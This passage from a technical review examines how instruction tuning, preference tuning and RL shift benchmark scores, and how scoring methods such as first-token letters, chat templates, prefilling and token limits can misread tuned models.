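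A similar experiment for the Think models produced larger side effects. Adding examples of precise instructions, such as word limits, raised MMLU from 52.4% to 64.1% and lowered HumanEval+ from 35.4% to 25.0%. These examples don't teach the subjects MMLU tests, such as law and medicine, so most of the gain is probably not new knowledge. Replacing the code examples in the basic mix with a different set lowered HumanEval+ to 22.6%, a larger loss than adding any unrelated data caused.

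Labels such as "code data" are even less useful for predicting scores at the DPO stage. When the team replaced half of a mixed set of preference prompts with coding prompts, HumanEval+ fell from 68.5% to 51.7%, while MATH, MMLU and GPQA each fell by less than two points. Removing the coding prompts lowered HumanEval+ by only 2.6 points. DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, and the difference between two programs may have little to do with whether they work. The team therefore chose its final mix by trial rather than by subject.

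### What happens to ARC in preference tuning

Olmo's tests for tuned models do not include ARC. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested models on ARC, MMLU, GPQA, MATH and HumanEval. They started with two models that had already had SFT on the same data, one based on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Qwen 2.5 7B. They applied DPO to each model separately with each of five public preference datasets, using the same training settings. TuluDPO and ORPO are general collections, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpful answers, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only code. The table gives the percentage-point change from each model's score after SFT.

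| Model | DPO dataset | ARC | MMLU | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TuluDPO | +3.0 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +10.6 | +9.3 |
| | ORPO | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| | UltraFeedback | +2.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +6.7 | +3.7 |
| | HelpSteer | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| | Code-Preference-Pairs | −9.9 | −2.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TuluDPO | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +6.9 | +7.8 |
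| | ORPO | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.4 | +5.7 | +6.0 |
| | UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +3.0 | +3.4 |
| | HelpSteer | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| | Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +11.9 |

With general data, the pattern resembles that of Olmo 3 Instruct. MATH and HumanEval scores rose most, while ARC and MMLU scores rose a little or not at all. Nearly all the ARC gains are uncertain, because a change must be at least about 3 points to stand out from sampling error. GPQA scores hardly moved, but both models scored only about 30%, so a loss would be hard to see. In Olmo 3, by contrast, DPO raised the Instruct models' GPQA scores by 7 to 8 points.

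The code dataset raised HumanEval by about 12 points in both models. It also lowered Llama's ARC score from 55.0% to 45.1%, a loss of about 116 questions, which is too many to be due to chance. Qwen's ARC score did not change. So a loss in one model does not predict a loss in another, even when the data, method and settings are the same.

It is also unclear whether Llama forgot any science. Djuhera's team ran ARC with 25 examples, as did the first Open LLM Leaderboard, which used the cloze format. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two common-sense tests that are usually scored in a similar way, fell by 7.0 and 6.5 points. MMLU, where the model normally chooses a letter, fell by only 2.3. Training on pairs of programs may have disturbed the probabilities Llama assigns to ordinary English sentences more than it damaged its knowledge, but the team did not rerun ARC with letters to check.

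Some of the gains on HumanEval do not carry over to HumanEval+. On the Llama model, ORPO data raised HumanEval by 6.7 points but lowered HumanEval+ by 1.7. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The code dataset raised both scores, by 12.8 and 7.3 points, so its effect is much better supported.

The preference labels contain a lot of noise. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers with a separate model trained to predict human preferences, its scores matched the labels on only 70 to 80% of the pairs in the four non-code datasets. A mislabelled pair trains the model to prefer the worse answer.

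### A tax on code completion that HumanEval does not measure

In HumanEval, models write whole functions, but programmers also use them to fill gaps in code. In this task, called infilling, the model sees the code before and after the gap and must supply only what is missing. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with the instruction-tuned versions released by the same developers. HumanEval Infilling has 1,033 problems, each made by removing a line from a HumanEval solution. SAFIM has 17,720 longer gaps in four programming languages. In BigCodeBench and ClassEval-Completion, the model completes a function from a written description. Each cell in the table gives the base model's score, then the tuned version's.

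| Model | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | BigCodeBench | ClassEval-Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9% | 39.6 → 40.2% | 26.2 → 29.6% | 37.9 → 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 71.0 → 61.9% | 48.0 → 46.4% | 39.7 → 46.5% | 35.9 → 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 73.3 → 54.9% | 62.9 → 55.3% | 51.8 → 57.5% | 36.1 → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 73.0 → 70.3% | 69.7 → 57.4% | 54.6 → 59.9% | 54.8 → 59.6% |
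| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 62.0 → 24.1% | 47.5 → 26.8% | 27.2 → 28.3% | 30.3 → 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 67.8 → 47.0% | 60.3 → 23.6% | 38.5 → 41.1% | 47.5 → 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 68.0 → 70.6% | 64.3 → 11.0% | 47.0 → 49.4% | 56.6 → 60.4% |

The tuned versions were better at completion in every case, but usually worse at infilling. Chang and colleagues call the infilling loss an "instruction-tuning tax". This loss grew with model size on SAFIM in both families.

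SAFIM provides the strongest evidence. The results for DeepSeek on HumanEval Infilling are less dependable because the paper's own problem-by-problem comparison contradicts them. In that comparison, the tuned 6.7B model solved 81 problems that the base model missed, and the base model solved 37 that the tuned model missed. That would put the tuned model about 4 points ahead, but the reported scores put it 21 points behind. The counts for the 1.3B model conflict with its scores in the same way. The cause may be a difference in how the models' output was cleaned up before it was run.

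The researchers read 50 failed answers per model and test, and the results support the idea that output habits matter here. On HumanEval Infilling, unnecessary code accounted for 10% of the failures of the 7B Qwen base model and 48% of those of its tuned version. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the share rose from 42% to 94% after tuning. A model that supplies the missing line and then continues with the rest of the function fails the test, even if that line is correct. The added code would also annoy a programmer, so the loss is real for users.

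Comparing released models doesn't show what else their developers changed between the two versions. Chang's team therefore tuned the 7B Qwen base model themselves, first on 75,000 coding instructions and then on 110,000 more, and tested it at 12 points during the tuning.

| Test | Base model | After 5% of the first set | After the first set | After both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | – | 81.7% | 78.0% | 81.7% |
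| HumanEval+ | – | 75.6% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| HumanEval Infilling | 71.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| SAFIM | 48.0% | 46.5% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| BigCodeBench, completion | 39.7% | 38.0% | 38.2% | 27.9% |
| ClassEval-Completion | 35.9% | 50.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | – | 12.7% | 14.6% | 37.9% |

In this controlled experiment, infilling scores fell only slightly. HumanEval Infilling ended 0.9 points below the base model, well within sampling error, and the average of three infilling tests fell by between one and two points. SAFIM ended 2.7 points lower, but it swung between 37% and 51% at intermediate checkpoints. With 17,720 problems, the choice of questions can't explain such swings, so the result depends heavily on when training stops. The much larger losses in the released models must have come from something in their developers' recipes that this experiment did not reproduce.

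HumanEval stayed between 76.8% and 82.3% at all 12 checkpoints, and was 81.7% both after fewer than 4,000 examples and at the end. Meanwhile, the DS-1000 score tripled and the BigCodeBench completion score fell to about 12 points below the base model's. Neither change was visible in the HumanEval score. In the released Qwen models, by contrast, tuning had raised the BigCodeBench score by 5 to 7 points at sizes from 7B up.

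### Stage reports since Olmo 3

Further stage-by-stage results from 2026 show no single pattern. In *EngGPT2* (2026), scores rose at both tuning stages. MMLU-Redux went from 66.8% before tuning to 73.2% after SFT and 75.5% after APO, a form of preference tuning. The paper calls the first gain marginal, but 6.4 points on a set of 5,700 questions is far beyond sampling error. The score on the AIME 2026 contest rose from 47% to 53% and then 70%, so mathematics again gained most.

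*TUDUM* (2026), by contrast, reports that scores fell on all three of its tests that resemble the six benchmarks covered here. It trained Qwen3.5-27B to reason in Turkish, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After 50 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 73.1% | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| HumanEval | 89.4% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| Turkish MMLU | 82.3% | 79.5% | 79.4% |

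HumanEval scores fell and then mostly recovered, but the test has only 164 problems, so neither change is clear. The size of the fall in GPQA is similarly uncertain. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the SFT checkpoint scored 5.7 points lower on GPQA than the previous checkpoint but 6.6 points higher on AIME 2025. The AIME gain amounts to about two of the contest's 30 problems, so it is weak evidence that SFT traded science ability for mathematics.

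The most complete results are from October. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on all six tests (again with HumanEval+) for a 32-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages, before and after its RLVR stage. The last column below gives twice the standard error.

| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | Change | Twice the standard error |
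|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.7% | 84.8% | +36.1 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.2% | 65.0% | +26.8 | 6.9 |
| MMLU | 77.2% | 86.7% | +9.5 | 0.7 |
| MGSM problems in English | 91.6% | 98.4% | +6.8 | 3.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 93.3% | 95.9% | +2.6 | 1.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.7% | 88.5% | −0.1 | 5.0 |

Five of the six scores rose by more than chance would explain. The rewards covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured data and the use of office tools, but not programming, which fits the unchanged HumanEval+ score. The model did improve on LiveCodeBench, a harder coding test, where its score rose from 51.4% to 61.3%.

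Much of the gain on MATH came from the model more often putting a box around its final answer, which the grading program needs. Raj and colleagues estimate that boxing accounts for 81 to 94% of the gain, depending on how they divide the answers. The model boxed 2,911 of 5,000 answers before RLVR and 4,612 afterwards, while its accuracy on boxed answers rose only from 86.4% to 92.2%. Its mathematical ability was also too high before RLVR to explain why it failed half of MATH, since it already solved 73% of the AIME 2025 problems, which are harder than most of MATH. RLVR raised its AIME score by only 1.5 points. Raj and colleagues did not do the same analysis for GPQA, where the gain of 27 points may also have more than one cause.

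The same RLVR stage did serious damage that none of the six tests showed. On XQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the share of Indian-language questions that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, and the model's score fell by more than half. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer. MGSM accepts a correct number whatever language surrounds it. The model's MGSM score for Indian languages rose from 79.6% to 84.6%.

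## Why can instruction tuning change a score without changing what the model knows?

Raj and colleagues measured a 36-point gain on MATH after RLVR, most of which came from their model putting its final answers in a box more often. Instruction tuning changes many aspects of how a model responds. A tuned model may explain before it answers, open with a polite phrase or refuse, and a test program designed for base models can misread all of these.

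### One question before and after tuning

In the question about which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, the correct option is (B) carbon dioxide. The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of the answer.

| First token | Base model, five examples | Tuned model, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| The | 0.01 | 0.960 |

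Likelihood scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters. It marks the base model right for choosing B and the tuned model wrong because the tuned model gives A a slightly higher probability than B. The tuned model may favor A because "A" is also a word that can begin an English sentence, rather than because it favors oxygen as the answer. If it could write out its answer, it would produce "The correct answer is (B) carbon dioxide."

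The error can also go the other way. On a question about a dangerous virus, a tuned model might begin "I can't help with that" while B is still the most probable of the four letters. The tester then credits the model with an answer that no user would receive.

### How often the letter and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured this for six instruction-tuned models on MMLU. They told each model to answer with only one letter, recorded which letter had the highest probability as the first token, and then let the model write its answer. They trained a second model to identify the option chosen in the written answer. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison and added Gemma 7B, the last model in the table.

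| Tuned model | Questions on which the two choices differ | Score from the written answer | Score from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

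First-token scoring gives every model here a lower score than scoring the written answer does, though the difference is less than a point for Mixtral and the Mistral models. The scores differ much less than the choices do. For Llama 2 7B, the two methods disagree on half the questions, but the scores are only 6 points apart. A disagreement affects the score only if one of the two choices is correct, and the cases where the written answer is correct are partly cancelled by those where the first token is correct.

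Gemma lost 20 points because it usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving its letter. Llama 2 models began with a space. Reading the letter from the right position helped a little, but the written answers were still more stable. When the researchers shuffled the options, Gemma and the Llama models changed their written choice less often than their first-token choice. Mistral 7B v0.2 changed both equally often.

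A model can also lose points on written answers by refusing to answer. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it scored zero there when Wang and colleagues graded its written answers. It scored much higher when they used the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

### Writing the start of the answer for the model

These models are old, but newer ones behave similarly. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tried a simple fix on eight tuned models in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They began each model's turn with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". This technique, called prefilling, makes a letter the natural next token. The table gives their MMLU results for five of the models, without and with prefilling.

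| Tuned model | Most probable first token is a valid letter | Score from letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 → 99.3% | 63.1 → 68.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 → 41.2% | 76.4 → 79.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 → 61.9% | 65.1 → 66.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9 → 97.0% | 68.9 → 69.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 33.9 → 72.1% |

Gemma 2 9B's score on ARC's Easy set rose from 38.6% to 96.6% with exactly the same parameters. Anyone who had compared the model with its base model by first token alone would have concluded that tuning destroyed most of its knowledge.

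More surprisingly, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 5 points too low, even though it was about to write something other than a letter on nine questions out of ten. The model's ranking of the four letters can evidently be informative even when all four are improbable. But a tester can't count on this, or tell from the score alone when the ranking is uninformative.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, propose adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers and treating the result as suspect if the total is below one half. They showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with five numbers to choose from. Three Qwen3 models usually began by answering the multiple-choice question instead. In one case, the letter A had a probability of nearly 1, while the five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹².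 The scoring program still turned those five tiny probabilities into a forecast.

When one reader answered correctly and another wrongly, the forecast was higher for the correct reader 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. Prefilling raised this to 62%. But in another task, Guo and colleagues found that the answers' probabilities ranked cases better than chance even when they were almost zero. A low total probability for the answers is therefore a reason to read what the model writes, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

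### Chat templates and the placement of examples

A tuned model has learned to answer inside a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from its own. Without the template, a question looks like any other text to be continued. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran mathematics tests with the template and a mathematical instruction, with the template alone, and with neither. Tuned models scored highest with both and consistently lower with neither. Some base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without a template, so giving the base and tuned versions of a model the same prompt can favor one of them.

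There are exceptions. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that adding the template lowered accuracy on all six models it tested, usually by a lot, so it left the template out. The kind of template can also matter. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compares two sets of markers for OpenThinker-7B's reasoning. Scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond differed by a point or less, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, was 41.8% with one set and 33.6% with the other.

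A tester who includes solved examples can put them all in one user message, above the real question, or present each as an earlier exchange in which the user asked and the model replied with a letter. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested both formats on ARC's Easy set with two examples and four wordings of the prompt. The table shows the lowest and highest score across the wordings.

| Model | No examples | Two examples in one message | Two examples as earlier turns |
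|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.1–88.3% | 36.6–78.2% | 89.3–89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.9–69.3% | 26.8–40.5% | 71.9–74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 65.3–70.4% | 46.3–59.2% | 72.9–73.6% |
| Falcon3 3B | 86.0–87.1% | 87.6–88.0% | 87.9–88.2% |

Putting the examples in one message greatly lowered the scores of three of the four models, while presenting the same examples as earlier turns in the conversation raised them. With one prompt wording, Llama 3.2 3B scored 36.6% or 89.5% depending only on where the examples were placed. The wording also had little effect on scores when the examples were presented as turns.

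Wang and colleagues found that an example inside a message can mislead a model. When they included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C" with a set of opinion questions, Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they only told it to start with a letter.

According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat templates*, the EleutherAI harness formats examples as separate turns by default when the user turns on the chat template. But its prompts don't suit every model. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) reports that the chat version of MMLU-Pro asks for step-by-step thinking in a way that prevents Qwen models from reasoning between their own special markers, where they learned to do it.

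### Answers that end too early or contain too much

Testers limit how many tokens a model may write. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct so far. Tuning on long chains of thought makes a model write more, so it can lower the score if the tester keeps a limit that was more than enough for the base model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues gradually lowered the limit for three reasoning models, accuracy fell. They list published tests of such models with limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) attributes a large drop in the accuracy of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to an earlier study's limit of 4,096 tokens.

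A higher length limit won't make every long answer correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers were wrong more often even when the model had finished them, probably in part because harder problems take more writing.

On HumanEval, the problem is usually extra text that a human reader would skip. A base model continues the function from its first line, and the tester can run the result as it stands. A tuned model may write "Sure, here is the function:", repeat the first line, complete the code and add an explanation. Python can't run the opening sentence, so passing the whole reply to Python produces a failure even if the code is correct. Chen and colleagues' rule of stopping at a new line that begins with "def" would make this worse by cutting off the tuned model's reply just before the function.

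If a tuned model's HumanEval score falls to near zero, extra text in its answers is a much more likely cause than a total loss of programming ability. A smaller fall is harder to attribute to extra text, because the model may add it only sometimes. lm-evaluation-harness's *Common pitfalls* advises users with unexpected scores to print the actual prompts and check whether the extraction rules match the format of the model's answers.

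### Five examples for the base model and none for the tuned one

To avoid such misreadings, Inspect Evals recommends running MMLU with five examples for base models and none for tuned ones. Its guide describes the original MMLU prompt as a fill-in-the-blank task, which suits a model trained to continue text, but some tuned models "get confused" by it and start discussing the problem. Inspect's own prompts specify the reply format, the word "ANSWER" followed by a letter, whether or not they include examples.

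Even this doesn't work for every model. Unless the user asks for a chain of thought, Inspect allows only 16 tokens. The guide lists trial results on 200 questions:

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored zero because it worked through the problems in writing, and its runs timed out after a little over 100 questions. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the zero can't measure the model's knowledge. Claude's parameters were the same in both runs, yet its scores under the two prompts differed by 18.5 points, which is far too large a difference to be chance.

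Following the recommendation in a before-and-after comparison changes the model and the prompt at the same time, though it is reasonable when the aim is to give each model a prompt that suits it. Suppose a base model scores 52% without examples and 63% with five, and its tuned version scores 62% without examples and 60% with five. A tester who follows the recommendation compares the base model's 63% with the tuned model's 62% and reports that tuning changed almost nothing. But tuning seems to have raised the score by 10 points when neither model gets examples, and lowered it by 3 when both get five. Reporting all four scores takes two more runs and shows how the apparent effect of tuning depends on the prompt.

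### When base models beat their tuned versions

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions. They tested the models on GSM8K, the English source of MGSM's problems, with zero and eight examples in the prompt, and on MATH-500 with two grading programs. The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points.

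| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MATH-500, standard grader | MATH-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
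| Kimi K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Without examples, the tuned Llama 3 70B solved 58.2% of the GSM8K problems, while its base model solved 90.8%. With eight examples, the tuned model solved 91.5% and the base model 95.4%. The four other models of 8 billion parameters or more follow the same pattern. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend more on familiar prompts than on reasoning.

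On the zero-shot test, though, the tuned Qwen3 0.6B scored 84.8%, while the tuned Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 67.6%. The smallest model in the study is unlikely to be so much better at school arithmetic than the largest, so something about the zero-shot test must have caused the larger tuned models to lose points on problems they could solve.

On MATH-500, the result depends on the grader. The standard grader uses rules about how an answer is written, while Math-Verify is designed to recognise equal expressions. Switching to Math-Verify raised the tuned Qwen3 14B from 78.0% to 84.4% and lowered its base model from 88.8% to 85.2%, so the tuned model trailed by 4 problems instead of 54. The switch also lowered the tuned DeepSeek V3.1's score by almost 6 points. Math-Verify also makes mistakes. It rejected a correct answer of 1/4 because the model had used a different LaTeX command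 for the fraction, and both graders rejected "C" where the stored answer was "(C)".

### Twenty different attempts against twenty similar ones

All these scores are pass@20, so a model gets credit for a problem if any of 20 attempts is correct. The two groups of models made their attempts differently. For the base models, the team used CoT decoding, which starts one answer with each of the 20 most probable first tokens and from then on always picks the most probable token.

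The tuned models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.05, which is almost no randomness. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their odds at T = 0.05 are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The 20 attempts will therefore often be nearly identical, and repeating a wrong answer does not raise the score. By contrast, a model that solves a problem in 15% of independent attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in 20.

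*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) suggests that this put the tuned models at a disadvantage. On GSM8K, the tuned Gemma 4 31B gave one opening token a probability of 0.995, while its base version spread the probability more widely. When the researchers forced the tuned model to begin with a less probable token, it was correct almost as often. CoT decoding would therefore have given tuned models a range of good attempts too. Munjal and colleagues left that experiment to future work.

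The team also used a small language model to extract the base models' answers from free text, while the tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer as a JSON object, a strict data format. The team repaired broken JSON automatically but did not test how much the format itself lowered scores.

With one attempt per problem, tuned models usually score higher than their base models. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured pass@1 on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 64.3% as a base model and 82.9% after instruction tuning, and the general Qwen2.5 7B scored 64.6% and 77.1%. The prompts contained no examples, which may have lowered the base models' scores. Still, these scores are a better guide to what a user gets from a single reply.

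The difference in sampling cannot explain why eight examples raised the tuned Llama 3 70B's score by 33 points, because nothing suggests that the team sampled its answers differently in the two cases. Munjal and colleagues also report that base models usually outscore tuned ones on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. But some of those figures look like copying errors, because the base versions of Llama 3 3B and SmolLM3 3B have identical scores in six of seven categories.

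### Has the ability changed, or only how to draw it out?

A lower score after tuning can mean that the model has lost the ability to solve some problems, or that it still has the ability but the prompt no longer brings it out. Munjal's GSM8K results favour the second explanation for the zero-shot deficit. Eight solved problems in the prompt are very little to learn arithmetic from, so the tuned Llama 3 70B must already have been able to solve most of the problems it failed without them.

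A higher score after training may not mean that the model has learned anything new. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven well-known papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most reported a score for the starting model well below what its developers or independent testers had measured. In some, even the score after training was lower than the starting model's score in a better-run test. One of the papers reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have drawn out something the model could already do. Chandak and colleagues argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least outperform putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

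An experiment that separates the two explanations has to give both versions of a model the same chances:

1. Tune a base model on known data and keep both versions.
2. Test both on the same questions, with and without examples and with and without the chat template. Use the same sampling method, number of attempts, token limit and extraction program throughout.
3. Grade the answers with two programs, and have people read those on which the programs disagree.
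4. Pick the best prompt for each version on half of the questions, and compare the versions on the other half.

If the tuned model's deficit disappears when each version has its best prompt, tuning changed which prompts draw out the ability. If the deficit remains under every prompt tried, a real loss is more likely, though an untried prompt might still work. If the tuned model scores higher but the base model matches it when given examples in the prompt, tuning removed the need for examples but added little ability that the test can detect.

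To make the result clearer, the experimenter could tune a third version of the model only on the form of the answers, for instance on very easy questions with boxed solutions. If this version gains as much on MATH as the fully tuned one, the mathematics in the full training data did not raise the score.

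## Does training for one test raise the others?

If tuning a model only on mathematics problems also raises its science score, the training has transferred between subjects. If the science score falls, researchers call this forgetting. Such transfer is expected in Epoch AI's "deep" world, where there is one underlying ability, but not in its "contingent" world. Tuning a model on one subject and testing it on others gives more direct evidence than correlations between the scores of many models.

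### From mathematics to science and code

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained two with SFT on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with its long reasoning switched on for one version and off for the other. They kept only solutions with a correct final answer. They trained the third with reinforcement learning (RL), using GRPO and a reward for correct final answers.

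| Test | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |

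Mathematics training raised the GPQA score by 13 points with long-reasoning SFT and by 15 with RL, and both gains are too large to be chance on 198 questions. The two scores differ by less than two points, or about four questions. The methods differ much more on code, where RL gained 11 points and both SFT versions lost 6 to 8. Someone who looked only at MATH-500 and GPQA would conclude that long-reasoning SFT and RL work about equally well.

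### An index that one planning test can dominate

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number. For each group of tests they compute

gain = average of (tuned score − base score) / base score,

and the transferability index is

100 × (gain on the other tests) / (gain on the mathematics tests).

An index above zero counts as positive transfer. For SFT on short solutions, the index over GPQA, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA is +741.5, which seems to mean mathematics training helped the other subjects over seven times as much as it helped mathematics.

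Nearly all of this comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 5.48. The relative changes were +0.14 on GPQA, −0.21 on LiveCodeBench and −0.07 on HeadQA. The average of all four is 1.34, and dividing it by the mathematics gain of 0.18 gives the reported index. Without ACPBench, the index would be about −25.

The jump on ACPBench is probably weak evidence of better planning. Huan and colleagues used its multiple-choice questions, and the base model's score of 10.7% on such questions suggests that the grading program could not read many of the model's answers. All three tuned versions scored between 65% and 69%, even though their scores on code differed widely.

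The paper gives indices of +68.6 for long-reasoning SFT and +79.6 for RL, but recalculating them from the scores in the same table gives about +86 and +84, which puts SFT slightly ahead. Without ACPBench, the indices are about −1 for SFT and +15 for RL, a much clearer advantage for RL. The paper also gives the average of RL's four scores as 60.0%, but it is 51.0%. The scores on individual tests are a safer guide than these summary figures.

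The index is also undefined if the base model scores zero on a test, as Llama 3.1 8B did on both AIME contests. And it can be positive even when a model's score on one of the tests falls. SimpleRL-14B, a Qwen2.5 model that other researchers had trained with RL on mathematics, has an index of +59.9, but its GPQA score fell from 49.2% to 39.1%. The 7B model from the same project also lost 8 points on GPQA, so RL on mathematics doesn't always help with science.

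Huan and colleagues also compared over 20 models that other groups had released, and found that RL models usually transferred better than SFT models. But seven of the nine SFT models in the main comparison began as instruction-tuned assistants, while the RL models all began as base models. On IFEval, the SFT model OpenThinker3-7B fell from 80.0% to 41.4%, while the RL model SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. They ended only 7 points apart, but OpenThinker3-7B's score had much further to fall because the model it started from could already follow instructions well.

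### Forgetting, or answers that the test cannot read?

Qwen3-14B, the assistant that Alibaba built from the same base model, lets the user switch long reasoning on or off. When Huan and colleagues tested it both ways, it scored 42.9% on IFEval with reasoning and 90.5% without. On HaluEval, a test of recognising false statements, it scored 5.5% with reasoning and 70.7% without. The parameters were the same each time, so forgetting cannot explain the differences. Long reasoning apparently interfered with how its answers were read or scored.

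The version with long-reasoning SFT scored 42.3% on IFEval and 2.3% on HaluEval, almost the same as the finished assistant with reasoning on, so its low scores are weak evidence that it lost the ability to follow instructions. It is harder to attribute the low scores of the version trained on short solutions to long reasoning, because that version scored just as badly (41.4% and 3.3%) without having learned to write it.

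In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The RL model did this, but the SFT model began by discussing the task and then kept going over the same points for more than 3,000 tokens. A user would rightly count this as a failure, whether or not the model could still write the email.

### Why RL may disturb a model less

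RL changes a model's output probabilities less than SFT does, and Huan and colleagues think this is why it preserves other abilities better. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities p and q, it is

KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q).

The result is zero if the two are identical. Suppose the base model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each. If tuning changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the tuned model's divergence from the base model is about 0.08. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. The measured averages on MATH-500 happen to be close to these values, at 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for SFT on short solutions. On IFEval, whose prompts are unrelated to the training problems, the averages were 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT.

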